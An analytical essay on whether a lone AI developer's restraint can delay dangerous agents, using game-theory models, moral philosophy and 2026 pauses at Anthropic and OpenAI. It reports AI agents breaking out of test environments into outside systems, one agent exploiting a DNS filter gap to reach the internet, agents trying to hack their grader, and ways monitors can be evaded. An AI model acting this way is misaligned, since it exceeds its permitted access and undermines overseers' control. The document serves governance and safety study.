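By the same calculation, only the leading developer can delay the first agents by holding back. If a developer in third place stops training agents, fewer people may use them, but probably not many fewer, since most of its customers would switch to a competitor. This assumes that rivals don't change their pace in response to the leader's decision.

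### What a delay is worth and what it costs

A month's delay is valuable only if people use it. Grace points out that a year's delay gives the world eight billion extra person-years, so people need to use only a tiny fraction of them well. During a delay, safety research continues, relations between governments change, and public opinion can shift quickly, as it did in February 2020 at the start of the pandemic.

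Amodei came to a similar view in 2026. In January he called substantially slowing AI untenable, but in September he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to advance alignment. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently, and that studying them for such problems would have been like doing psychology experiments on bacteria. But he wants the companies to slow down together, so his argument supports the value of extra time more than it supports one company stopping alone.

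Grace quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks holding back only postpones the problem. He wrote that if Google DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, Facebook's researchers would destroy the world perhaps a year later, and that two years after the leader can do so, five others will be able to. Grace replies that even a couple of years could be worth a lot, and that regulation or public distaste often slows a technology for much longer. She suspects that people who worry about AI treat even slight pressure as irresistible and any temporary delay as worthless.

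A developer that stops also loses influence over how other companies behave. Amodei says that when recruits tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for a responsible practice, those companies become more interested in that practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that a company can exert this pressure from second place, and that Anthropic's effort to lead pushes others to race. If he is right, a developer that slowed down a little would lose much less influence than one that left the field.

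A developer that holds back loses the chance to study the newest models, though it could still study the ones it has. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race for superintelligence would also leave less time for alignment and draw resources away from safety work. The most serious disadvantage of holding back is that a less careful developer may take the lead.

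If others will build the same systems a month later, a lone leader who holds back delays benefits such as new medicines by about a month. People often cite these benefits as a further reason not to hold back, and a delay of years can matter a great deal. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But someone who thinks a lone leader's restraint causes almost no delay cannot also count years of lost cures against it.

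Restraint lowers the risk of disaster if

D × b > g + s

where b is the reduction in risk from each month of delay, g is the added risk from having a less careful developer in front, and s is the added risk from lost influence and research. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each month is worth 0.5 percentage points, the less careful developer adds 2 points and the other losses add 1. Restraint then breaks even at six months:

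| Delay | Gain from time | Losses | Net change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.5 points | 3 points | 2.5 points higher |
| 8 months | 4 points | 3 points | 1 point lower |
| 13 months | 6.5 points | 3 points | 3.5 points lower |

If the rival were equally careful, the losses would drop to 1 point and two months would be enough. With these numbers, a leader one month ahead should not stop alone, because stopping would be harmful rather than futile.

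Some people think careful developers greatly reduce the risk, so it is harmful if one falls behind. But much of what careful developers do, such as testing a model for longer before release, takes time, and they cannot do much of it if they refuse to give up any of their lead. Grace doubts that it matters much who switches on superhuman agents in the worst case, where nobody can control the agents' goals.

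### Grace's model and the replies to her

Grace built a spreadsheet to test the belief that a careful developer should race a careless one. In one of her examples, AI built without safety work has a 7% chance of causing doom and another 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival does no safety work, and it has a 5% chance of producing a bad future even with safe AI. If the careful developer also races, it has a 50% chance of finishing first. If it works only on safety, it cannot finish first, but its work gives the rival half the protection of full safety.

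In Grace's model, the careful developer should still do as much safety work as it can instead of racing. A simplified calculation that counts doom and a mediocre future as equally bad shows why. If both developers race, the chance of a bad outcome is 14% when the careful one wins and about 18% when the rival wins, an average of 16%. If the careful developer does only safety work, the rival is certain to win, but the chance of a bad outcome falls to about 12%.

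The result depends on how much of the safety work reaches the rival. In the simplified version, racing becomes the better choice if the rival gets less than about a sixth of the benefit. Friends of Grace's objected that nobody knows whether the other side will use the research. Publishing it helps, but a rival in a hurry may skip any method that takes extra time or makes its product worse.

Grace also lists valuable technologies that people have slowed or avoided for safety or ethical reasons, including nuclear energy, geoengineering and the genetic modification of humans. US regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although strep A killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Commercial and medical value therefore does not guarantee that people will pursue a technology. But in most of these cases a law or a widely shared norm held everyone back, so they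 are better evidence for collective restraint than for one company stopping alone. Few of the technologies had customers as eager as those for AI agents.

Another reply is that a leader that can delay for only a few months may do better to save the delay until models are close to being dangerous, when safety researchers will have more realistic systems to study. Grace accepts that this is plausible. But it is an argument about when to hold back, and a leader that keeps waiting for a better moment may lose its lead before it has held back at all.

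### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

The argument so far concerns only effects. Many people feel that a laboratory should not build something dangerous even if a rival would build it the next day. In his 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, the British philosopher Jonathan Glover considered a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons and says, truthfully, that someone else would otherwise take it. Glover notes that a hired killer or a gas-chamber supervisor could say the same.

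Glover judges decisions mainly by their consequences, so he looks for ones the scientist has overlooked. The scientist could do useful research elsewhere, which the other applicants might not. Refusing on principle makes weapons work slightly less respectable and lets the scientist campaign against it without seeming a hypocrite. Such effects can grow as people follow one another, as when people sell a currency because others are selling it. But Glover admits they may be too weak to justify refusing the job if the scientist is obscure and has a large family and no other work. A leading AI laboratory's refusal would have much more influence because it would be widely reported.

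William MacAskill (2014), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, applies the same reasoning to careers. If a charity worker saves ten lives a week and the next-best applicant would have saved nine, the worker saves only one extra life a week. He argues that an engineer who joins a petrochemical company may likewise do no harm, since someone else would have done the same work. He does not extend this argument to hit men or concentration camp guards.

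The comparison with a job fits an individual researcher better than it fits a company. An employer with one vacancy hires one person, so an applicant who accepts keeps another out. AI development has no such limit. A company that trains agents usually adds to those its rivals are training anyway, and it also adds computing power, competition and discoveries that others can copy. So even if others would train agents anyway, they may not be doing it in place of a company that holds back.

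Other arguments apply when harm builds up from many contributions. Glover imagines 100 bandits who each steal one villager's lunch of 100 beans. Later, each bandit instead takes one bean from every villager's bowl, so no bandit noticeably harms any villager, but the villagers still go hungry. He concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm.

Shelly Kagan's *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) relies on probability instead. Suppose a butcher orders 25 chickens each time 25 have sold. A customer has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 more, so the expected effect of buying one chicken is (1/25) × 25 = 1 chicken. This reasoning works for agents if each one in use adds some risk of a serious accident. It works less well for a single event, such as the creation of the first agent that can survive outside its maker's control. If one developer avoids causing that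 event, another may do so a month later.

The philosopher Julia Nefsky is sceptical of such calculations. As *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) explains, she draws on Mark Budolfson's argument that a shopper who knows how much slack the supply chain has can be confident that a purchase won't trigger any change. That objection is weaker for a leading AI developer, because it is one of a handful and accounts for a large share of the effect.

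Nefsky also rejects the idea that people should simply do their part. In a case she takes from Derek Parfit, ten thousand people each have a pint of water they could add to a cart for ten thousand thirsty men. One pint gives each man only about a drop. In *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, Nefsky (2023) argues that adding a pint counts as doing one's part only if it could help. If the aim is only to express solidarity, one could hold up a banner and keep the water. Similarly, a laboratory that stops training agents only to show disapproval could write an open letter instead. Nefsky thinks an act can help without making the difference by itself, but in *The problem of collective impact*, Andrea Asker (2023) argues that this account fails by Nefsky's own standards.

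### Effects and responsibility

A person may be to blame for an act even if it makes no difference. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either shot would have killed him. Each can say that the man would have died anyway, but both clearly acted wrongly. Parfit argued that they did so because together they killed him. In a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), he withdrew the claim that morality ever needs to appeal to what people do together. He now wanted to explain why the gunmen were wrong by considering each person's act alone.

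Parfit also gives a case in which the right choice depends on what others will do. Four people can save a hundred trapped miners, and a fifth could either join them or save ten people elsewhere. The fifth should go elsewhere, because the miners will survive anyway. By the same reasoning, a laboratory that wants to reduce risk should ask where its staff and computing power would do the most good, given what its rivals will do.

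If two laboratories each train a dangerous agent and say the other would have done so anyway, both may be right that they could not have prevented the harm alone, even though they could have prevented it together. *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), by Richard Yetter Chappell, argues that if everyone else is certain to cause the harm, there is no point in holding back, and the others are at fault. But a laboratory can seldom be certain that its rivals will go ahead, especially if they justify their own training in the same way.

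Philosophers disagree about how much responsibility depends on effects. Carolina Sartorio argues that people can be responsible for things they did not cause, while Philip Swenson holds that responsibility requires making a difference. In everyday judgments, people do take replaceability into account. Wu and Gerstenberg (2024), in *If not me, then who?*, propose that people hold someone more responsible the harder it would have been to replace them. On that view, a laboratory with an eight-month lead over its rivals has less of an excuse than one with a one-month lead.

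Some people would refuse to take part whatever the effects. Glover discusses Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn's statement in his Nobel lecture that lies may come into the world and even dominate it, but not through him. Glover admires people who live by this principle but thinks it can be self-indulgent, since others may suffer so that they can keep a clear conscience. If a careful laboratory's withdrawal raised the risk of disaster, this would be a serious objection to withdrawing on principle.

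### Building a system that is not an agent

A developer that doesn't train agents can still build something useful in a world where many others do. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI", which would explain the world and answer questions about it without pursuing goals of its own. One part would form theories to explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities.

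One proposed use of the Scientist AI is to check other systems' actions. When an agent proposes an action, the Scientist AI estimates how likely it is to cause harm, and ordinary software blocks it if the probability is too high. The estimate should take account of every plausible theory. Suppose the risk of harm is 0.1% under a theory with a 90% chance of being right, and 30% under a rival theory with a 10% chance. The weighted average is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 30%, or about 3.1%, so software with a 1% limit would block the action. A system that used only the more likely theory would estimate the risk at 0.1%, and the action would be allowed.

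This reason for restraint applies even if nobody else holds back, because a good checker becomes more useful as others deploy more agents. However, the checker only helps if people use it. Companies might install one to satisfy customers, insurers or regulators, but a criminal with a downloaded agent would not.

In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a Montreal non-profit with about $30 million in starting funds, to develop the idea. He told the Guardian that LawZero first aimed to show that the method works, so that donors, governments or AI companies would pay to train such a system on the scale of the leading models. He also said that a checker must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. That is demanding, since Anthropic alone spent more than three hundred times LawZero's starting funds on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

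A checker could also be too slow, which is Gwern's objection to human approval, but an automatic check that takes a tenth as long as the action would slow the agent by only about 9%. The checker could also raise false alarms. If it wrongly blocks 1% of harmless actions, an agent that takes 100 harmless steps has a 63% chance of at least one needless interruption. Operators could reduce both problems by checking only risky actions, such as payments or changes to other people's computers, but they would have to know in advance which actions are risky.

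It is less clear whether a weaker system could check a stronger one. Recognising a good solution is often easier than finding it, but an agent can spread a harmful plan over many steps that each look harmless. Agents may also attack the checker. Amodei describes an incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents tried to hack into the system that graded their performance.

Other people might also use a Scientist AI to build an agent. Someone could ask it which action would best achieve a goal, carry out the answer, report the result and ask again. A short program can do this automatically, and the program and the AI together would be an agent. A developer that released the AI's weights, as DeepSeek did with R1, could not prevent this.

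## When would developers hold back if others did too?

A developer that would achieve little by stopping alone might still stop if it expected its rivals to do the same. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, distinguishes two situations in which everyone would be better off holding back together. In a prisoner's dilemma, each developer gains by racing whatever the others do, so even a reliable promise from its rivals would not stop it. In an assurance game, also called a stag hunt or trust dilemma, each developer prefers to hold back if the others do, and races only because it fears they won't.

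People often call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma on evidence that fits an assurance game equally well. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, a news report from the summer of 2026, uses the term because slowing down together may be safer, while a laboratory that slows alone risks defeat. Both points are true of either game, but in an assurance game a laboratory would stop if it knew that its rivals had stopped, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it would carry on. When asked at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered "I think so", and Amodei said he would prefer that. The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, take the exchange as a sign that each company would slow down if its rivals did. That would make the race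 an assurance game, though neither answer commits a company to anything.

### How much trust holding back requires

Suppose two developers each choose whether to hold back or race, without knowing what the other will do. These invented numbers give the value of each outcome to one of them, and the other faces the same choice:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer holds back | 4 | 0 |
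| Developer races | 3 | 2 |

If the rival holds back with probability p, holding back yields 4p on average and racing yields 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Holding back is better when 4p > 2 + p, which means p > 2/3. If each developer thinks the probability is lower than that, both race and get 2, although both would get 4 by holding back. If racing alone yielded 5 instead of 3, racing would average 2 + 3p, which is more than 4p for any probability p, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma.

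If all five of a developer's rivals must comply, the chance that they all hold back has to exceed 2/3. If they decide independently and each holds back with probability p, then p⁵ has to exceed 2/3, so the developer has to be about 92% sure of each one. With twenty rivals, it has to be 98% sure of each. But rivals may not decide independently. If the same law or frightening accident would persuade either all five or none, the developer only has to be 67% sure that the whole group will hold back.

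The example also assumes that one defector spoils the result, so a university with a small agent matters as much as OpenAI. Suppose instead that weak developers are certain to race, but that this only reduces the value of joint restraint among the strong ones from 4 to v. If q is the chance that all the strong rivals hold back, holding back is worth vq and racing is still worth 2 + q, so holding back pays when

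q > 2 / (v − 1)

If v is 3.5, q has to exceed 80%, so a developer with two strong rivals needs to be about 89% confident that each will hold back. If v falls to 3, even complete trust isn't enough. Strong developers can therefore leave any number of weak ones out of an agreement, as long as the weak ones do little harm in total.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, use a general version of this matrix to find what helps AI companies cooperate. The three researchers, then at OpenAI, list greater trust and a favourable change in any of the four payoffs. In the matrix above, a one-point change in any payoff lowers the required confidence from 67% to 50%:

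| Change | What might cause it |
|---|---|
| Joint restraint is worth 5, not 4 | customers pay more for safer systems |
| Holding back alone is worth 1, not 0 | customers stay with a cautious company |
| Racing alone is worth 2, not 3 | regulators fine a company that cuts corners |
| Joint racing is worth 1, not 2 | companies learn that a race is more dangerous than they thought |

Companies are also more likely to hold back if they expect to face the same rivals for years, because each can threaten to race later if the others race now. This can turn a prisoner's dilemma into something like an assurance game, but it works less well if AI advances so fast that there is no later chance to retaliate. Askell and colleagues also admit that real cooperation comes in degrees, that a company may neglect safety without intending to, and that rivals may disagree about whether it has broken an agreement.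 In their model, companies cooperate by investing enough in safety and otherwise keep competing.

### Which game the developers are in

Much depends on how bad developers think a race would be for themselves. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) arrives at a prisoner's dilemma by defining a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's:

U = m_own − ψ × m_rival, with ψ > 0

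More capability always raises U, so each country cuts safety work to the minimum. This result depends on the formula having no term for a disaster that would strike both countries. The paper justifies the omission by calling defeat by a rival an immediate danger and misaligned AI a prospective one. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) attributes the same dilemma to people who favour racing and rejects it, arguing that racing increases various risks and makes the opponent more likely to race.

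Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race between states to build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability at nearly every mental task, is an assurance game. Supporters of a race say the first state to succeed would gain a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman reply that, if so, rivals might go to war to stop the project, losing control of the system would threaten the state that built it, and the few people who controlled it could seize power at home. They conclude that each state should prefer that nobody builds superintelligence.

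In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. (The printed matrix fits their description only if the column player's payoff is listed first.) If p is the chance that the other state holds back, holding back has the higher expected value when 10p > 1 + p, or when p is more than about 11%. This is why they think imperfect verification could be enough. But the threshold is low because they chose 10 for joint restraint, and they offer no measurement to support that number. In another of their examples, the United States would race if it saw a 10% risk of losing control of its own system but a 20% chance that China would build one if it didn't.

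*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that choose between pausing and racing, where racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Their choices depend on how bad they think a catastrophe would be compared with the value of winning. If they think it would be minor, both race, especially when they are level. If they think it would be bad enough, both pause whatever the other does. In between, they may be in an assurance game, where each prefers to pause if the other does. Or, if one is well ahead, the leader may pause while the follower races in the hope of overtaking it. An agreement built on trust would not stop the follower, because it prefers to race even when it knows the leader has paused. An experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found a similar pattern.

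Companies may hold back even if they care only about profit. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, pause and resume while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. When the more capable firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. The firms race if the risk is low and slow down to match the progress of safety if it is high. At intermediate levels, either outcome can last. When they slow down, the leader pauses but the follower keeps racing until it catches up, so a follower that is catching up may still be cooperating.

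### More developers and more information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model of an AI race, in which teams have no option to stop. Each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI, so taking precautions reduces a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

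Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e. But if it would have won anyway, which has a probability of 1/n, its AI is now more dangerous, at an expected cost of ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

s = μ / (en)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. Safety falls as n rises, because a team that will probably lose has less reason to worry about what happens if it wins.

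If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the most capable one wins and takes only as much care as its lead allows. With e at 1, a lead of 0.3 means a safety level of 0.3 and a 70% chance of disaster. When e is 1 and μ is 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
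| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

More teams and more information usually raise the risk, but more teams can also lower it. If μ is 10, so that capability matters much more than cutting corners, and each team knows only its own capability, the risk falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

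The model leaves out most of what could make an agreement work. In it, teams choose once and cannot negotiate or respond to what others do. The model also assumes that every new team is equally likely to be strong, which is not true of the groups that R1 equipped.

Its warning applies to information about how capable rivals are, but information about whether they have stopped is more useful. In *Racing to Ruin*, where stopping is permanent and the danger ends once everyone has stopped, two firms that can each see immediately when the other stops never go beyond a certain level of risk. Fudenberg and Koh say that the argument extends to any number of firms. The last firm still developing would prefer to stop, the firm before it can foresee this, and so on back to the first. Having more developers therefore need not prevent cooperation if all of them take the danger seriously and can see what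 the others do.

If each firm is slow to learn that the other has stopped, the first to stop falls behind in the meantime, and both may race forever. Faster news can also keep both firms racing when each suspects that the other might never stop, because a firm that can quickly confirm its rival has stopped loses little by waiting for the rival to go first.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, estimates how the number of competing companies affects a race between them. Gan models the period between the arrival of AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and the arrival of AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Moving faster improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize, but the other companies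 share the added danger.

| Laboratories | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five, racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three, under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan set up the model to have three racing laboratories spend 50% and face a 75% risk, so the direction of the changes means more than the exact figures. If one laboratory alone adopts the common rule's pace, the other two cut their spending only to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. Restraint by one laboratory therefore achieves 27% of the reduction in risk that the common rule does. However, in the model each laboratory creates a third of the danger. One laboratory's restraint would achieve less if most of the danger came from whichever was in front.

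### What R1 changed

DeepSeek made it cheaper to join the race by publishing its recipe and weights, and with more developers, it is more likely that someone will misjudge the danger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 count of 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, and warns of the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious developer determines the outcome. If each developer has an independent 5% chance of mistaking a dangerous project for a safe one, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 23% with five developers and over 97% with 72, even if all of them mean well. But few of those 72 could train an agent close to the best, and a mistake by a group that is years behind would usually do less damage.

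Defection also became harder to detect, because a developer that starts from a downloaded model needs only a few hundred chips for a run like R1's. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about verification because they expect superintelligence to need huge, visible data centres and to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. They acknowledge that more efficient training would make control harder, and they think arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed because its military and civilian uses look alike. Agentic training has the same problem, since the run that produces a useful coding assistant may also produce a model that is good at hacking.

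Publication can also make cooperation easier, because racing alone is worth less if rivals can copy a breakthrough within months. In the matrix, lowering that payoff from 3 to 2 reduces the required confidence to 50%. In Gan's model, if every laboratory published its findings immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, laboratories publish much less, so a company that makes a breakthrough can still expect a lead of some months.

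An agreement to hold back depends most on the developers near the front, which after R1 included DeepSeek and later Xiaomi as well as the American leaders. They could hold back together without waiting for every university and start-up, but not indefinitely. As training gets cheaper, weaker developers approach the level at which the leaders stopped, and they can do more harm. In the matrix, this lowers v towards 3, and even leaders who trust one another completely would start racing again unless the agreement had by then been extended to the developers catching up with them.

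## What happened when leading laboratories paused, slowed or promised to?

Anthropic and OpenAI both held back some of their training in 2026, without any agreement that their rivals would do the same. These decisions are the nearest thing to a test of the futility argument, although the longest known delay was only about six weeks. Early that year, however, Anthropic had withdrawn a promise to pause if it could not make its models safe enough.

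### Anthropic's withdrawn promise

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. It consisted of if-then commitments. For example, if a model became able to help people make biological weapons before stronger safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause development and release until they were. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund on the website of the research organisation GovAI.

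Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, released on 24 February 2026, no longer contains the promise to pause. Anthropic (2026) explains that the old policy had become hard to apply. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could not argue that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to prove that it was high. A longer laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. Some of the safeguards for later models were also more than any single company could provide. RAND, an American research institute, had judged it "currently not possible" to protect model weights from the most capable state hackers.

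Anthropic's main reason, given in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), was that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that nobody would benefit if the company stopped training models while competitors carried on.

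In Hirschman's terms, the policy's objection is one of perversity, since Anthropic fears that pausing alone could make the world less safe. The objection is also a forecast, and Anthropic acknowledges that the situation has not yet arisen. It is much stronger against a year-long pause than a two-week one, because a less careful company would need time to take the lead.

Anthropic's old promise was always conditional, and so weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund point out that a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if competitors did not meet similar standards. In 2023 this applied only in an extreme emergency, but the second version of the policy extended it to any case in which a rival had reached a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Under version 3.0, Anthropic starts with the safeguards it already has and promises more expensive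 ones only if its rivals adopt them or it has a clear lead, whereas before it started with strong safeguards and could relax them if its rivals had none.

The starting point matters a great deal in an assurance game. If two companies both followed the old policy, they would start by holding back and continue to do so until one of them went ahead. If both followed the new policy, they would start by going ahead, and each would wait for evidence that the other was ready to stop. The same two companies, with the same preferences, could therefore end up racing under the new policy but not under the old one.

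Williams and Freund were unhappy at first that Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause. A pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic thought the danger was serious, and might have pushed governments or other companies to act. They also feared that competitors would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules. But they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and concluded that it was better for the company to admit this than to maintain a promise it would not honour. The old policy had also given Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. They would have liked more unconditional promises in return, such as a minimum level of spending on safety.

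### When Anthropic would still have to delay

An appendix to the policy sets out three commitments that depend on what competitors do:

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close | delay as long as necessary to make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, unless it loses its lead |
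| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong case for safety | match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Anthropic sets a high bar for calling a model "highly capable". A model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, defined as within a factor of five, or if automated research has plausibly doubled the rate of progress in AI. If more computation and better algorithms normally produce a ninefold gain in a year, a doubled rate would fit two years' gains into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

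None of the commitments requires a delay in the situation that prompted the rewrite, where several companies have such models and at least one is careless. If Anthropic had four close competitors, each with an independent 90% chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all four met it would be only 66%. The policy doesn't count developers who are far from having such a model, so a careless university group would not release Anthropic from its promise.

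Anthropic's commitment for when it is ahead may rarely apply, since its lead over OpenAI in November lasted about a week. Anthropic also decides for itself whether its lead is significant, and the policy does not specify how many months "soon" covers.

Anthropic can still pause in other circumstances, as it made explicit in version 3.1 in April. It has also made the futility argument harder to use inside the company. If Anthropic judges that the industry as a whole is creating a high risk, and justifies a release partly by arguing that its own model adds little, it must explain in a risk report how its safeguards compare with its competitors', what good the release would do and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report.

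### OpenAI's pause in August

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well some of its models could attack software, reducing their safeguards to see their full ability. The models broke out of the test environment and got into OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the models also hacked four other services, which OpenAI has not named.

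The same month, staff at leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that by August all the frontier companies had signed it and settled on the word "pacing". The word commits them to little, because a company can say it is pacing itself at almost any speed.

OpenAI then slowed down for a second reason. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that in early August the company said it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had "critical" hacking ability. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to Anthropic's policy, required it to slow work on Astra until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI also paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

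On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks. Smaller runs and tests continued, but its largest planned reinforcement learning runs, the kind of training the futility argument is about, were still on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives the Hugging Face incident and the Astra findings as the reasons, and describes work on securing research systems, monitoring models' written reasoning and improving alignment.

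Anthropic did not announce a matching pause, saying its guardrails prevented the misaligned behaviour that might make one necessary. But in July and August it too had disclosed that its models had got into real outside systems during tests. Beijing Business Today (北京商报), in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), reported that Anthropic responded by moving about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work, freezing the settings of some reinforcement learning environments and pausing non-essential training. If this second-hand report is right, Anthropic took some of the same steps as OpenAI without calling them a pause.

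OpenAI slowed GPT-6 Astra only briefly, and had launched it by 11 September, five weeks after revealing its concerns. It had also begun to rewrite its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The framework did bind OpenAI in August, but a company can rewrite a voluntary rule when it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic revised its own policy before its models reached the levels that might have forced it to stop.

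### OpenAI's pause in September

OpenAI's next pause followed a smaller incident. On 20 September an agent was training on search tasks using a stored copy of the web and was not supposed to have access to the live internet. It found a gap in the filter on the Domain Name System, which translates website names into numerical addresses, and used the gap to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and staff received it three minutes later, according to Beijing Business Today.

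OpenAI stopped the affected run. *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (IANS, 2026) reported that the company later decided to pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as their use with tools. Ordinary ChatGPT users noticed nothing. Eleven days passed between the incident and the end of the pause, but OpenAI announced the wider pause on 25 September and ended it on 1 October, so most of its frontier training may have stopped for only about a week.

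OpenAI made lasting changes. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes training frontier models without live internet access and using the company's strongest models to test the barriers continually. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. A model now needs one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. OpenAI also decided not to restart the run that had escaped, and planned a new one with more alignment training.

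During the pause, OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally they would produce a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI said it expected to pause again as new problems emerged (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

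The futility argument is weak against OpenAI's pauses because they lowered risks that its own models created. If OpenAI had kept training agents behind a faulty filter, some of them might have attacked outside systems, adding to any attacks by its rivals' agents. The argument is stronger when the danger comes from a level of ability that several companies will soon reach.

### Amodei's essays and Anthropic's delay

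In his September essay, Amodei asks all the leading companies to slow down, for two reasons. He writes that progress has become drastically faster since about the summer because AI is increasingly able to help build its successors. He also fears that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as misaligned as those in the Hugging Face incident, but more capable, could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

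Amodei proposes three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators, such as METR, the same kind of access as employees, so that they could check its training methods and report incidents. Banks already work with resident supervisors in a similar way. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. This would need government support because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step whatever its rivals did.

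The first step slows a company only a little, and it could make the other steps possible, since resident evaluators could tell each company whether its rivals had really slowed down. The evaluators would have to avoid revealing how capable the rivals' models were, because that information could make a race worse.

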